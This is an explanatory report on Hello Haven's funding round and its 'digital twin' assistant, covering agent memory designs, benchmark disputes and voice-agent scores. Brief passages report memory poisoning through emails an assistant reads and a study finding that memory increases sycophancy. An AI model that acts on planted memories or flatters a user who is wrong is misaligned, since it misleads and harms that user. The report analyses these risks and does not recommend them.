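# Hello Haven's $15 million funding round and its plan for a personal AI digital twin

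## What did Hello Haven announce, and how much of it is known?

Hello Haven is a startup that makes Haven, an AI assistant for keeping track of one person's life and handling everyday chores by phone, text, email and app. Its founders are Frank Addante and Duc Chau, who earlier helped start the advertising-technology company Rubicon Project. On 17 September 2026 Hello Haven launched and announced $15 million in pre-seed funding led by the venture firm Mayfield. It calls the product a personal AI "digital twin".

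Nearly everything public about Haven comes from the company. The claims about what the product does and how much people use it are from the September announcement, as the news site RuntimeWire reported it. An App Store listing from the spring, also written by the company, adds some detail. No reviewer appears to have published a hands-on test.

Products of this kind run on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text should come next. This lets them answer questions, summarise a long email thread or draft a letter, but a language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions with tools, so it can send the email as well as write it. Reuters' *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup*, from March 2025, defines agents as "systems that use AI to perform actions on their own".

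Context is what the system knows about the user and the situation when it answers or acts. With an ordinary chatbot, the user supplies it by hand. The venture firm a16z, which has a financial interest in the idea because it invested in a comparable assistant called Town, describes users typing in the background, getting an answer that isn't quite right, adding screenshots, emails and Slack messages, and finally copying the result to wherever it belongs. An assistant that can already read the user's mailbox and calendar would spare them most of that work. A writer at the newsletter Platformer who signed up for Town got an assistant with a name, a personality and an avatar, and could "take or leave" it, at least for the moment. Haven has not yet received a comparable review.

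People use "digital twin" to mean two different things. Engineers use it for a running computer model of a physical object, such as a jet engine. Applied to a person, it can mean software that predicts how that person would answer a question. Uare.ai, another startup backed by Mayfield, uses it in this second sense. In its funding announcement, *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence*, the company promises digital counterparts that "mirror how you think, speak, and make decisions". Landymore (2026) describes another example in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, in which a mother gave an AI system her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away.

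The phrase can also mean a delegate, software that acts on the person's behalf. A delegate can return a pair of shoes without predicting its owner's opinions. Haven is mostly a delegate, by the company's description, but some of its work would take some prediction, such as chores that call for taste or judgement (declining an invitation or choosing between two flights) and the drafts Hello Haven promises in the user's own voice. Software that predicts a person very well may still have no means of running errands, so evidence that it can imitate someone doesn't show that it can act for them, though the label "twin" makes the two easy to confuse.

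### The round

A pre-seed round is a startup's earliest outside funding, which founders usually raise before they have meaningful revenue. Equidam's *Startup Valuation Delta* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the company has at most a minimal first version of its product and no venture capital firm owns a stake yet. Equidam puts typical pre-seed valuations at around $5 million for the whole company, a third of the $15 million in cash that Hello Haven raised.

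Hello Haven's round also looks large against Carta's data. According to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026), which draws on the startups that use its ownership-tracking software, US companies raised $3.19 billion across more than 11,500 pre-seed instruments in the second quarter of 2026, or a little under $280,000 per instrument. An instrument is one investor's contract and a round may include many of them, so that average can't be compared directly with Hello Haven's round. But $15 million is close to half a percent of that quarterly total, which is a lot for one startup.

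Hello Haven disclosed no valuation, and it may not have set one. Most early investors now use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which they pay today and receive shares when a later round sets a price. Carta (2026), in a newsletter on data through the first quarter, found that 77% of early-stage deals used SAFEs and only 15% sold shares at an agreed price. SAFEs are less common in larger rounds. Carta's *A disappearing middle* reports that priced rounds become as common as unpriced ones at about $3 million, although in the newsletter's data SAFEs are still the majority between $3 million and $4 million. A $15 million round could take either form, and the company has not said which it used.

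If Hello Haven did use SAFEs, it may have no valuation to disclose, but the SAFEs would probably have a cap, which is the highest company value at which the investors' money can turn into shares. Caps are usually slightly above what both sides think the company is worth at the time, according to Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026). For SAFEs above $2.5 million, the median cap was $35 million in the second quarter of 2026, and the 75th percentile was approaching $60 million.

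The standard SAFE counts the new money inside the cap, so investing $15 million at a $35 million cap would entitle investors to at least 43% of the company before the next round. At a $60 million cap, they would get at least 25%. Founders seldom give up 40% of a company in their first round, so a SAFE round of this size probably had a cap well above the median. This inference is based on other companies' deals, and Hello Haven's may have been unusual.

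The other gap concerns who paid. A lead investor negotiates the terms and normally puts in the largest share, and the word implies that somebody followed. The company has named nobody else. On an older page about its AI investing, Mayfield's *AI + Human = Human²*, the firm said it liked to write first checks of $1 million to $4 million. So either Mayfield went far beyond its former habit here or a good part of the $15 million came from investors whom the company did not name. (Or some of both.)

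Comparable startups have disclosed more. When Yutori, an AI assistant startup founded by two former Meta executives, also raised $15 million in 2025, Reuters reported that Radical Ventures led the round and that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Felicis took part. In October 2026, Wabi (2026), a personal assistant company, announced in the headline of a press release that it had raised $55 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Companies tend to publish flattering numbers, so Hello Haven's silence might reflect a modest valuation. It might equally reflect the use of a SAFE or a preference for privacy.

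### What the company says Haven does

According to the company, Haven builds a private memory graph for each user. A memory graph stores facts as people, things and events with labelled links between them. For example, it might link a sister, a birthday dinner and a restaurant to record whose birthday it is and where the dinner will be. Software can follow these links more easily than it can search old messages, so if the user asks to move the dinner, it can find the restaurant's number and the guests who need to know.

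Hello Haven also says that the assistant draws on more than 500 AI models and technologies and connects to more than 100 applications. Both numbers seem higher than necessary. "Technologies" has no obvious boundary, and several services resell access to hundreds of models through a single interface, so a small company can reach a count like 500 without training any models itself. The number of models matters less than the quality of the orchestration layer, the software that decides which model and which tool handles each step of a task.

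A connector, which links the assistant to an application, may let the assistant only read information, such as a calendar entry, or also make changes. The total of 100 does not show how many connectors allow changes. The difference is large in practice because if the assistant can read an airline booking but not alter it, the user still has to make the change.

The chores on the company's list are briefings, inbox triage (sorting incoming mail by what needs attention), follow-ups, orders, returns and phone calls. They vary a good deal in difficulty. A morning briefing is a standing instruction, a request the user makes once and the assistant carries out repeatedly. It mostly involves reading and summarising, and a dull one wastes a minute of the user's time. Placing an order spends money. For a return, the assistant has to follow a shop's own rules and deadlines, and on a call it has to talk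 live with a stranger who may not want to talk to it. The company has published no success rate for any of the six chores, so it is not known whether Haven does them equally well.

Addante says that he built the product for himself after burnout, and that he has ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), which often makes it hard to keep track of tasks and finish them. The App Store description fits this account, since it addresses someone with a packed schedule and "about a hundred tabs open at any given moment". It helps that a founder who needs his own product will notice its failures quickly. But he is only one user, and he has an engineering team to fix whatever annoys him, so his satisfaction is a poor guide to how satisfied other users will be.

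### Two million interactions

The announcement's only usage figure is a total of 2 million interactions since August, when the company reportedly opened a private beta, a test release for selected users. That is a large number for a test, but the company has not published the information needed to judge how large.

If the beta opened on 1 August, 47 days before the announcement, the total works out to about 43,000 interactions a day. That would take about 2,100 active users at 20 interactions each per day, or about 8,500 at 5 each. If the beta opened on 31 August, the daily average would be nearly 118,000, which would take roughly 5,900 or 23,500 users at the same rates. The total is therefore compatible with anything from about two thousand to more than twenty thousand active users, and this range doesn't account for uncertainty about what counts as an interaction.

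The answer depends even more on what counts as an "interaction", which has no standard meaning. It could cover a message from the user, each reply, an automatic briefing, or every email that the assistant sorts in the background. If every sorted email counts and the average beta user receives 100 a day, 430 people could produce 43,000 interactions a day without typing anything.

A running total also doesn't measure retention, the share of users who are still there after a week, a month or three months. Haven would reach 2 million interactions if 20,000 people each used it 100 times in their first week and then gave up, or if 2,100 people relied on it daily from the start. Investors would value those two companies very differently.

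The interaction count doesn't measure completed tasks either, and a failed task can add more to it than a successful one. If Haven arranges to return a pair of shoes at the first request, that might be two interactions. If it picks the wrong order, asks for the receipt twice and then fails to book the courier, that might be a dozen.

An older example from the same market shows that an app's downloads and registrations can far exceed its paying subscriptions. PreSeed Now, a newsletter on young British startups, profiled Addie, an app for people with ADHD. Its makers reported 54,000 downloads and 29,000 registered users. It had 600 paying subscribers, about 2% of registered users. Addie is a different product, and its makers were still experimenting with its price, so the ratio is not a forecast for Haven.

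### An app that was already there in May

The August date is also questionable because Hello Haven's App Store page already offered a free iPhone and iPad app on 29 May 2026, with four ratings that averaged five stars. According to the release notes, "Labs" features, including an experimental browser agent (software that operates websites for the user), were now open to all users. The update also added connections to third-party apps and improved scheduled text messages and the handling of email replies. These improvements imply that an earlier version was already sending scheduled texts, so the product had evidently been running for some time before that.

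There are three possible explanations for a private beta starting in August when the app was already out in May. Anyone may have been able to download the app in May, but only people with an invitation could open an account, so "all users" meant a small group. Four ratings would fit that, although most people never rate an app. Or the company may have rebuilt the product over the summer and started a fresh test with new users. The May description gives some support to this second explanation. It marketed Haven as "Your Second Brain", for drafting messages, managing calendars and reminders, and automating repeated chores across apps. It didn't mention a digital twin, phone calls, orders or returns, all of which feature in the September claims. Or August may just be when the company began counting.

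The available sources do not explain the difference. If Haven had no users before August, 2 million interactions would suggest fast early uptake. But if people who already had the app in May kept using it, some of those interactions came from an existing audience of unknown size, and the total is little help in judging how quickly new users arrived.

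## How can an AI assistant remember a person over months?

No technical description of Haven's memory graph appears to be public. Zep and Mem0, which sell memory software to developers, have published detailed accounts of their systems, and Haven's may work in a similar way.

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each time it answers, it reads a prompt containing the user's request and anything else the surrounding software has added. If an assistant mentions a birthday from last spring, the software has found the date in storage and put it in the prompt. A prompt's maximum size, called the context window, is measured in tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). The hard part is choosing, from months of messages, the few facts the model needs for the current task.

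### From a message to a stored fact

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's graph engine, Graphiti. Graphiti first saves each message word for word, with the time it was sent. A language model then reads the message with the four before it and lists the people, places and things mentioned.

A new name may refer to someone or something already in the graph. For example, "Dr Osei" and "my dentist" could be the same person. The software converts each name into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers, then looks up the closest matches and runs a keyword search. The language model compares the candidates with the conversation and decides whether the new name belongs to an existing entry.

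Next, the model writes each fact as a link between two entries. The link keeps a pointer to the original message, which is useful when a user wants to know where the assistant got an idea.

Each link can also store four times. Two are when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. The other two are when the system stored the fact and when it marked the fact as out of date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of such designs, treats the distinction between these two pairs as critical. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she moved house a month ago. The assistant needs the date of the move to work out where she was living three weeks ago. It needs the date it learned of the move to explain why it sent a parcel to her old address on Sunday.

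When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts already in the graph. If it contradicts an old fact, the software sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. The old fact is not deleted, so the history stays available. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* describes the same rule.

Mem0 originally used a riskier method. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic system in which a language model compared each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones. The model could then add the new fact, merge it into an old one, delete an old one that it contradicted, or do nothing. Because the model could delete facts, a single misunderstanding could erase a true one. Mem0's 2026 version only adds facts, so old and new ones are stored together and the retrieval step has to determine which are current.

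### A change of dentist

Take a user called Maya, who texts her assistant on 3 March that Dr Osei at Park Street Dental is her dentist. On 12 June she writes that she has switched to Dr Lind at Harbour Dental. A memory like Graphiti would hold roughly these links before and after the June message:

| Stored link | Source | Before 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya → patient of → Dr Osei | Text, 3 March | True from 3 March, no end date | True from 3 March to 12 June |
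| Dr Osei → works at → Park Street Dental | Text, 3 March | True from 3 March, no end date | Unchanged |
| Maya → patient of → Dr Lind | Text, 12 June | Not in the graph | True from 12 June, no end date |
| Dr Lind → works at → Harbour Dental | Text, 12 June | Not in the graph | True from 12 June, no end date |

The dates look more exact than they are. When a fact is in the present tense, Zep's instructions tell the model to use the date of the message as the start date, but Maya may have been seeing Dr Osei for ten years by then.

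On 8 September Maya asks for a check-up, "not before ten". Graphiti can search its graph in three ways. It looks for facts close in meaning to the request, so "check-up" can lead to "patient of". It looks for matching words. It also follows links outward from a starting point, and starting from whatever the latest messages mentioned makes recent topics more prominent. Graphiti then ranks the results, for example by how often each item has come up in conversation.

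In its tests, Zep added the 20 most relevant facts and their dates to the prompt, along with short summaries of the people and things involved. Maya's prompt would show an end date in June for Dr Osei and no end date for Dr Lind. By following one more link, to Harbour Dental, the assistant gets from "a check-up" to the right practice.

The assistant needs the remaining detail, "not before ten", for this booking, but it may not be a lasting preference. If Maya had a school meeting that week, storing it as a permanent rule would needlessly rule out every 9.30 slot from then on. If she is never up before ten, she will have to repeat herself unless the assistant stores it. Her message doesn't make clear which is true, so a careful assistant would ask.

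The June message was also unusually clear. If Maya had written "saw Dr Lind today, all fine", the model might reasonably have inferred that Dr Lind was a specialist. The assistant would then treat both dentists as current and might book with either.

### Three other ways to remember

The simplest alternative is to put the whole history into every prompt. This avoids losing details in storage, and on short histories it can be more accurate than a graph. Chhikara and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on conversations of about 26,000 tokens. The model answered 72.9% of questions correctly with the full history, against 68.4% with the graph version of Mem0. But with the full history, one answer in twenty took 17 seconds or more, compared with 2.6 seconds or more with the graph.

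The result reversed on longer histories. Rasmussen and colleagues tested the larger GPT-4o on chats of about 115,000 tokens, and it scored 60.2% with the full chat and 71.2% with Graphiti. The typical answer took 29 seconds with the full chat and under 3 seconds with Graphiti, which put only 1,600 tokens into the prompt. Both models date from 2024, and current ones probably handle long prompts better.

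A user's email would soon exceed a model's context window. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) puts current context windows at 200,000 to 1 million tokens. A user who gets 100 emails a day, at 300 tokens each, would add 30,000 tokens a day and fill a 1-million-token window in about five weeks.

Written notes are much cheaper, and people can read and correct them. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code keeps notes on users' preferences and feedback in its "auto memory," according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The typical failure is a missing detail, because nobody can tell what will matter in six months. In a test on short conversations, Rasmussen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo answered 94.4% of questions correctly from the full conversation and 78.6% from summaries of each session.

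Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 with and without a graph, which allows a fairly direct comparison between graphs and notes. The basic version stores facts as short sentences. Adding a graph doubled the amount of stored text but raised the overall score only from 66.9% to 68.4%. The graph version did better on questions about dates (58.1% against 55.5%) but worse on questions that combine facts from several sessions (47.2% against 51.2%). The second result weakens the usual argument for graphs, which is that links should help join scattered facts. A company's choice of a graph is therefore weak evidence that its product remembers better than one with a good set of notes.

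A more ambitious idea is to change the model itself. Training a model sets its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A developer could train a small set of extra weights on Maya's messages, so that the model could answer questions about her dentist without being given notes about him. The startup Engram, which launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, appears to be working on this. Engram (2026) calls its product "the learned memory layer for AI", but its customers are organisations rather than individuals, and its early partners include Microsoft and Notion.

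With this approach the developer pays for a training run whenever the memory changes, and has to store separate weights for each customer. Mistakes are also hard to fix. No single weight stands for Dr Osei, so nobody can simply look up the fact, give it an end date or delete it. That is a serious drawback for someone whose dentist, address and job all change.

A graph also takes a lot of computation, since filing one message can require several calls to a language model. Chhikara and colleagues measured Zep's graph at more than 600,000 tokens for a 26,000-token conversation, because it kept a full summary at every entry as well as the facts on the links. They work for Mem0, and Zep disputes the way they set up its product. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that many errors in graph memories now come from picking out the wrong names at the start, and fewer from the search. For example,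 if the system files Dr Lind as two people, a search can follow the links correctly and still miss facts stored under the second entry.

Investors are still funding new versions of the idea. Graphon Labs (2026) raised $35 million in November for a memory that uses graphons, mathematical objects that describe the pattern of links in very large graphs. Dina (2026) explains in *Graphon Labs raises $35m Series A to stop AI agents forgetting* that the software maps the connections between a company's documents, videos and images, and records where each piece of information came from and when it changed. Graphon Labs' chief executive, Arbaaz Khan, compares ordinary AI search to digging through pages torn out of a book.

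### The tests, and a quarrel over them

Most published scores come from two tests released in 2024. One of them, LoCoMo, consists of long chats between two invented people, spread over up to 35 sessions. Language models wrote the chats with human help. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) reports 50 chats, but Mem0 used a version with ten. Some questions ask for a single fact, and others require the system to combine facts or work out a date. Another language model marks the answers against a key.

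LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history, which in the usual version runs to about 115,000 tokens. Some questions are about facts that change partway through the history, and others can't be answered from the history, so the right response is to say so. LoCoMo has no questions about changed facts, so it wouldn't test Maya's switch of dentist.

Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* makes that complaint as part of a public dispute with Mem0. In April 2025, Mem0 had reported a LoCoMo score of 68.4% for the graph version of its own product and 66.0% for Zep. Zep replied that its product really scored 75.1% and that Mem0 had set it up wrongly, for instance by labelling both speakers in each chat as the user. The software would then have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Zep also pointed out that Mem0's best version had scored lower than putting the full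 chat history in the prompt.

The 75.1% figure was a correction. According to *LoCoMo*, a page by the rival project Hebb Mind, Zep had earlier claimed 84%, a separate audit cut that to 58.4%, and Mem0 published a rebuttal accusing Zep of setting up Mem0 wrongly. So one product had four scores on the same test, between 58% and 84%, depending on who ran it and how.

Both companies now report far higher numbers, and each reports outscoring the other on LoCoMo. The table compares the figures in Zep's *Agent memory built for production* with those on Mem0's comparison page.

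| Test and who reports it | Score for Zep | Score for Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, from Zep | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| LoCoMo, from Mem0 | 83% | 92.5% |
| LongMemEval, from Zep | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| LongMemEval, from Mem0 | 71.2% | 94.4% |

The 71.2% comes from tests Zep ran with GPT-4o around the start of 2025, and Mem0 compares it with its own results from 2026. Another Mem0 page gives 63.8% as the LongMemEval score for the full history, but in Zep's paper that number is Zep's own score with a smaller model. Mem0's list of LoCoMo scores marks Zep's 94.7% as "claimed" but leaves Mem0's own 92.5% unmarked. Figures like these mean little until an independent tester runs both products on the same model with the same settings.

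Even then, LoCoMo would be a poor test. Penfield Labs checked the answer key and found errors in 99 of the 1,540 answers, so a perfect memory would score about 93.6%. Zep's 94.7% and the 93.9% that Graphon Labs reports are both higher. A system can score that high only if it sometimes repeats the key's mistakes or the marking is lenient.

There is good evidence that the marking is lenient. Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong answer to every question, and the marking model accepted 63% of them. It rejected most wrong names and dates but usually accepted vague answers on the right topic. Mem0's paper includes an instruction for the marking model to be "generous". An assistant marked this way could get credit for recalling only that Maya had some appointment about her teeth.

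Penfield Labs also points out a different weakness in another benchmark, LongMemEval. The LongMemEval chats now fit inside most models' context windows, so a high score may show only that the model can find things in a long prompt.

Newer tests are meant to fix these problems. BEAM, which appeared at a 2026 conference, uses histories of up to 10 million tokens. Mem0 reports scoring 64.1% on it at 1 million tokens and 48.6% at 10 million, and in April it had found no BEAM results from Zep. Mem0's score for following a user's stated preferences did not fall with length. It was 88.3% at 1 million tokens and 90.4% at 10 million, so a rule like "not before ten" may survive better than other kinds of detail.

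*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds questions that go beyond recalling a stated fact. In one example, a user mentions adopting a rescue dog and much later asks what pet food to buy, and the system has to connect the two. But it keeps all the original LoCoMo questions, including those with wrong answers in the key. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), LongMemEval-V2 tests what an agent remembers from working on websites, such as the steps of a procedure or a recurring failure.

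The most relevant result for an assistant that runs errands comes from MemoryArena, a test in which later parts of a task depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores got only 40–60% on MemoryArena. An assistant may be able to name Maya's new dentist when she asks but still book with the old one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces a test for this kind of error, MERIT, which checks whether the agent's actions used the latest version of a fact, regardless of what the agent said.

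### Errors that come with memory

A date on a fact helps only if the assistant uses it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for storing dates but ignoring time when it searches, which can bring up outdated facts. The prompt still shows the dates, so a capable model can rule out Dr Osei, but a weaker one may not. On questions about changed facts, Rasmussen and colleagues found that Graphiti raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.2% to 83.3% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. An assistant that sends routine requests to cheaper models could have the same problem.

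Slow filing can also leave a memory out of date. When Chhikara and colleagues loaded conversations into Zep, searches run straight away often failed, but the same searches worked much better several hours later. This is a rival's measurement from 2025, and Zep may well be faster now. A delay of hours would matter to someone who emails about a new dentist in the morning and phones at noon to book a check-up. In a single chat, the recent messages are still in the prompt, but they may not be when a user switches from email to phone.

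Other facts are wrong when they are first stored. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a stored memory as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Zep and Mem0 both instruct their models to pick up things that users only imply, which makes such errors likely. If a user keeps asking about her father's heart medicine, the assistant could record that she has a heart condition herself. Outsiders can also plant false memories, for example through an email that the assistant reads.

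A wrong inference can persist even when the user switches to another company's assistant. Gaertner discusses a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into Gemini, its own assistant. The user pastes in a profile the old assistant compiled, adds it with one click, and may never check it line by line.

Memory may also make models too agreeable. The AI company Writer reported in a paper, *Recalling Too Well*, that memory systems increased sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong, by as much as 25 times. Zep, which sells a memory system and so has an interest in the result, replied that the 25-fold figure was for Mem0 and that its own product stayed close to the level without memory on two of the paper's three tests. The 25-fold figure also doesn't show how often a user would notice the problem, because the rate without memory could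 be low.

Zep blames two design choices. Writer's instructions told the model to answer "solely" from stored memories, and Mem0's default settings throw away the assistant's side of the conversation. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose Maya once insisted that flossing was pointless and the assistant disagreed. If Mem0 stored only her messages, the model would read her opinion months later with nothing to suggest that it was wrong.

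Zep's remedy is to store the assistant's replies as well, which it reports was the strongest fix in Writer's paper. But a system can store a reply and still fail to find it. When Rasmussen and colleagues asked GPT-4o about things the assistant had said, it got 94.6% right with the full chat and 80.4% with Graphiti, the largest drop for any type of question. An assistant that makes phone calls for its user, for example to a dentist, would also need to remember what it said on them.

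## How does it carry out tasks by phone, text, email and app, and how often does it succeed?

Hello Haven has not published a technical account of how Haven carries out tasks, but most agents share a basic design, which one example can illustrate. Suppose Maya texts her assistant on 15 September: "The blue running shoes are too small. Can you send them back?"

### Returning a pair of shoes

Software matches Maya's phone number to her account, looks up her recent purchases in the memory, and puts the results in a prompt with her message. The prompt also lists the available tools, such as searching mail, opening a web page, placing a call or texting the user. The model writes a short plan, then names the first tool to use and its inputs, in this case a search of her mail since July for "running shoes". The software runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. This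 loop continues until the model marks the errand as finished or the software stops it at a time or cost limit.

The first plan is mostly guesswork because it is made before the model has looked up the order. If the search turns up two pairs of blue shoes, one of them for Maya's son, the model needs to add a step to ask Maya which pair she means.

Each turn of the loop can go to a different model. A small, cheap model can pick the order confirmation out of a dozen emails, but working out whether a "final sale" clause covers a discounted pair is harder and may justify an expensive one. The orchestration layer can choose the model by fixed rules, or it can try the cheap model first and switch to a more expensive one if the answer fails a check. Phone calls also require a fast model, because a ten-second delay is too long in conversation.

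Sometimes the cheap model is the right choice. LiveKit's *Benchmarks*, from a company that sells software for voice agents, covers 100 situations at a hotel front desk, including bookings, billing questions and callers who try to trick the agent. In the August 2026 results LiveKit recommended Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model from Google. It passed 82% of the scenarios and had the fastest responses, at a fraction of the cost of models that did about as well. (It also failed nearly one in five.)

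The assistant finds the order email through a connector, which Maya set up by signing in to her email provider and approving a list of permissions. The provider issued a token, a long code that allows only some actions, for example reading mail but not deleting it. The connector sends the provider a structured request and receives the sender, date and text in separate fields, so the assistant has little to misread. The email contains the order number, the price and a link to the shop's returns page.

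The shop is small and offers no connector, so the assistant has to use the website as a person would. A browser agent opens the page on a remote computer and gives the model a screenshot or a text version of it. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing the order number, and the software carries it out and sends back the updated page. One form might take twenty rounds. A pop-up can confuse the agent, and a login code sent to Maya's phone or a test to block bots can stop it. Hello Haven already offered both connectors and a browser agent in May, though the browser agent was experimental.

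Before submitting the form, the assistant texts Maya to ask whether it should return the blue shoes, ordered on 2 September for $84, for a refund minus a $6 fee. A good confirmation includes the item, the amount and anything she can't undo, because busy people say yes to "Shall I go ahead?" without checking the details. If the assistant asks about everything, the user ends up doing the errand herself. A common compromise is to let it read freely but require approval before it spends money, deletes something or writes to a stranger. Building this rule into the software is safer than relying on the model to follow it. For example, the tool that submits the form can require Maya's approval before it runs.

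The shop accepts the return but never sends a shipping label, so the assistant phones the shop. There are two main ways to build the voice. In the older way, one program turns the clerk's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads it aloud. To reduce the combined delay, each program starts before the previous one has finished, so the voice may be speaking the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Newer speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound directly. Some are also full-duplex, meaning they listen while they talk, so the clerk can interrupt.

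With either design, the assistant can't easily tell when the clerk has finished speaking, because a pause may mean the end of a sentence or that the clerk is looking something up. Waiting longer to avoid interrupting people slows every reply. *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), SpaceXSI's announcement of its own speech-to-speech model, puts the model's delay at under one second. The model costs 8 cents a minute, according to 杨's Chinese news report *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), so a fifteen-minute call, including time on hold, would cost $1.20. That is cheap compared with paying a person for the same time, but expensive for an app if users ask for several calls a day.

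The clerk promises to email a label within a day and gives a reference number. The assistant saves the number, the promise and a summary of the call, so Maya has a record if the shop later denies promising the label. The software should also keep its own log of every tool it ran, with the result and Maya's approval. If the system crashes, the log shows whether the form has already been submitted.

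The assistant then texts her that the shop has accepted the return, that the label should arrive tomorrow and that she has until 2 October to drop off the parcel. It shouldn't tell her that the return is done, because she still has to drop off the parcel. A good assistant also schedules itself to check tomorrow that the label came.

### Requests without an end date

Maya might add, "From now on, remind me before a return window closes." The software stores this standing instruction with a trigger, either a time (every morning at seven) or an event (a new order confirmation arrives). Whenever the trigger fires, the loop starts again with a new prompt. Maya isn't there to explain what she meant, so the model has only her stored wording and whatever the memory search finds.

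A reminder is harmless, but some standing instructions approve things the user hasn't seen. When Maya approved the shoe return, she knew the item and the fee. If she tells the assistant to send back anything that doesn't fit, she is approving returns of things she hasn't bought yet. A spending limit, an end date and a rule that the assistant asks about anything unusual would help.

Failures are also harder to notice. If Maya hears nothing about her shoes, she will ask, but if the assistant skips a reminder, she may find out only after the deadline. Small failure rates also add up with repetition. A daily briefing that works 99% of the time has a 74% chance of running for 30 days without a failure, and it will fail three or four times a year on average.

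### How errors add up over eight steps

The shoe return has roughly eight steps: identify the shoes, find the order, read the shop's rules, get Maya's approval, submit the form, phone about the label, save the reference number and report back. If each step works 97% of the time and failures are independent, the whole return succeeds about 78% of the time (0.97⁸). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 92% of the time, which cuts failures by nearly two-thirds.

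Independence is probably a pessimistic assumption. Some errands are difficult at every step, for example because the shop has a badly built website and unhelpful staff, so failures tend to fall on the same errands. In the extreme case, if every failure fell on the same 3% of errands, 97% of errands would succeed.

A single weak step can matter more than all the others. If the phone call works 72% of the time and the other seven steps each work 99% of the time, the errand succeeds about 67% of the time. Making those seven steps perfect would raise the success rate only to 72%.

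Checks and retries can help a lot. After submitting the form, the assistant can look for the shop's confirmation email and try again if it doesn't come. Suppose that every step starts at 97%, that a check notices some share of the failures, and that the assistant then gets one more try with the same 97% chance:

| Share of failures noticed | Success per step | Success over eight steps |
|---|---|---|
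| None | 97.0% | 78% |
| Half | 98.5% | 88% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 95% |
| All | 99.9% | 99% |

A second try is often worse than the first, because a model that misread the "final sale" clause once will probably misread it again. It helps to check the result against separate evidence, such as the shop's email, rather than the model's own assessment, and to retry by a different method, such as phoning after the form has failed.

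Some steps are also unsafe to repeat. Submitting a form twice may open two returns, though repeating an email search does no harm. If the page freezes just after the assistant submits the form, it should check the order's status before trying again.

Some mistakes get past almost every check. If the assistant picks the wrong blue shoes at the start, the form, the call and the report can all go as planned and Maya's son will still lose his trainers. Her confirmation is the best chance of catching this, but only if the message specifies which shoes.

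### Scores on customer-service calls

The published tests closest to this kind of work are the τ-bench family, which began in 2024 with text conversations. A language model plays a customer, and the AI agent under test plays the company's representative, with access to the company's records and rules. A program then scores the agent by comparing the final records with what they should contain. *TAU-bench Retail*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, lists cancelling orders, changing addresses and checking order status among the retail tasks.

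*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) moved 278 of these tasks to simulated phone calls. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The voice agents of the time completed 31–51% with clean audio, and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. The researchers attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agents' own behaviour rather than to faults in the simulation.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. The best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to *𝜏-voice*, an article by Sierra, the company behind the test. Much of the gain came from a single model that reasons before it speaks. 杨 reported that Grok Voice 3.0 had reached 71.6% by October, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. That is still below the roughly 85% that the best text models had already reached on the same tasks.

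Scores are much lower on a harder test, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026). It ran five commercial voice systems through 3,825 conversations about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and navigating on foot. In the first five settings, the caller phones an institution because its self-service system has already refused them, which is roughly Maya's position when the label doesn't come. All the audio is telephone quality, and most calls also have noise, muffling and dropouts.

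The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which scored 67% on τ-voice in April, succeeded on 49.0% of single tries. It left the records (or the walker) in the right state in 77.9% of conversations, but success usually also required taking the right actions and, in some scenarios, saying or refusing the right things. Success also depended heavily on the subject. One system's score ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% across settings, so success with shoe returns would be weak evidence of success with insurance claims.

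| Test | Model | Date | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-voice | gpt-realtime-1.0 | August 2025 | 30% | Sierra |
| τ-voice | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | April 2026 | 67% | Sierra |
| τ-voice | Grok Voice 3.0 | October 2026 | 71.6% | 杨 |
| DuplexWorld | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | August 2026 | 49.0% | Bhosale and colleagues |
| Blind head-to-head calls | Grok Voice 3.0 | October 2026 | 94.8% | SpaceXSI |

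The last row comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported by the model's maker. In the same comparison, GPT-Live-1 completed 87.4% of tasks and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 89.1%. A model that scores 95% in one test and 72% in another faces different tasks in each, so a company has a wide choice of scores to advertise.

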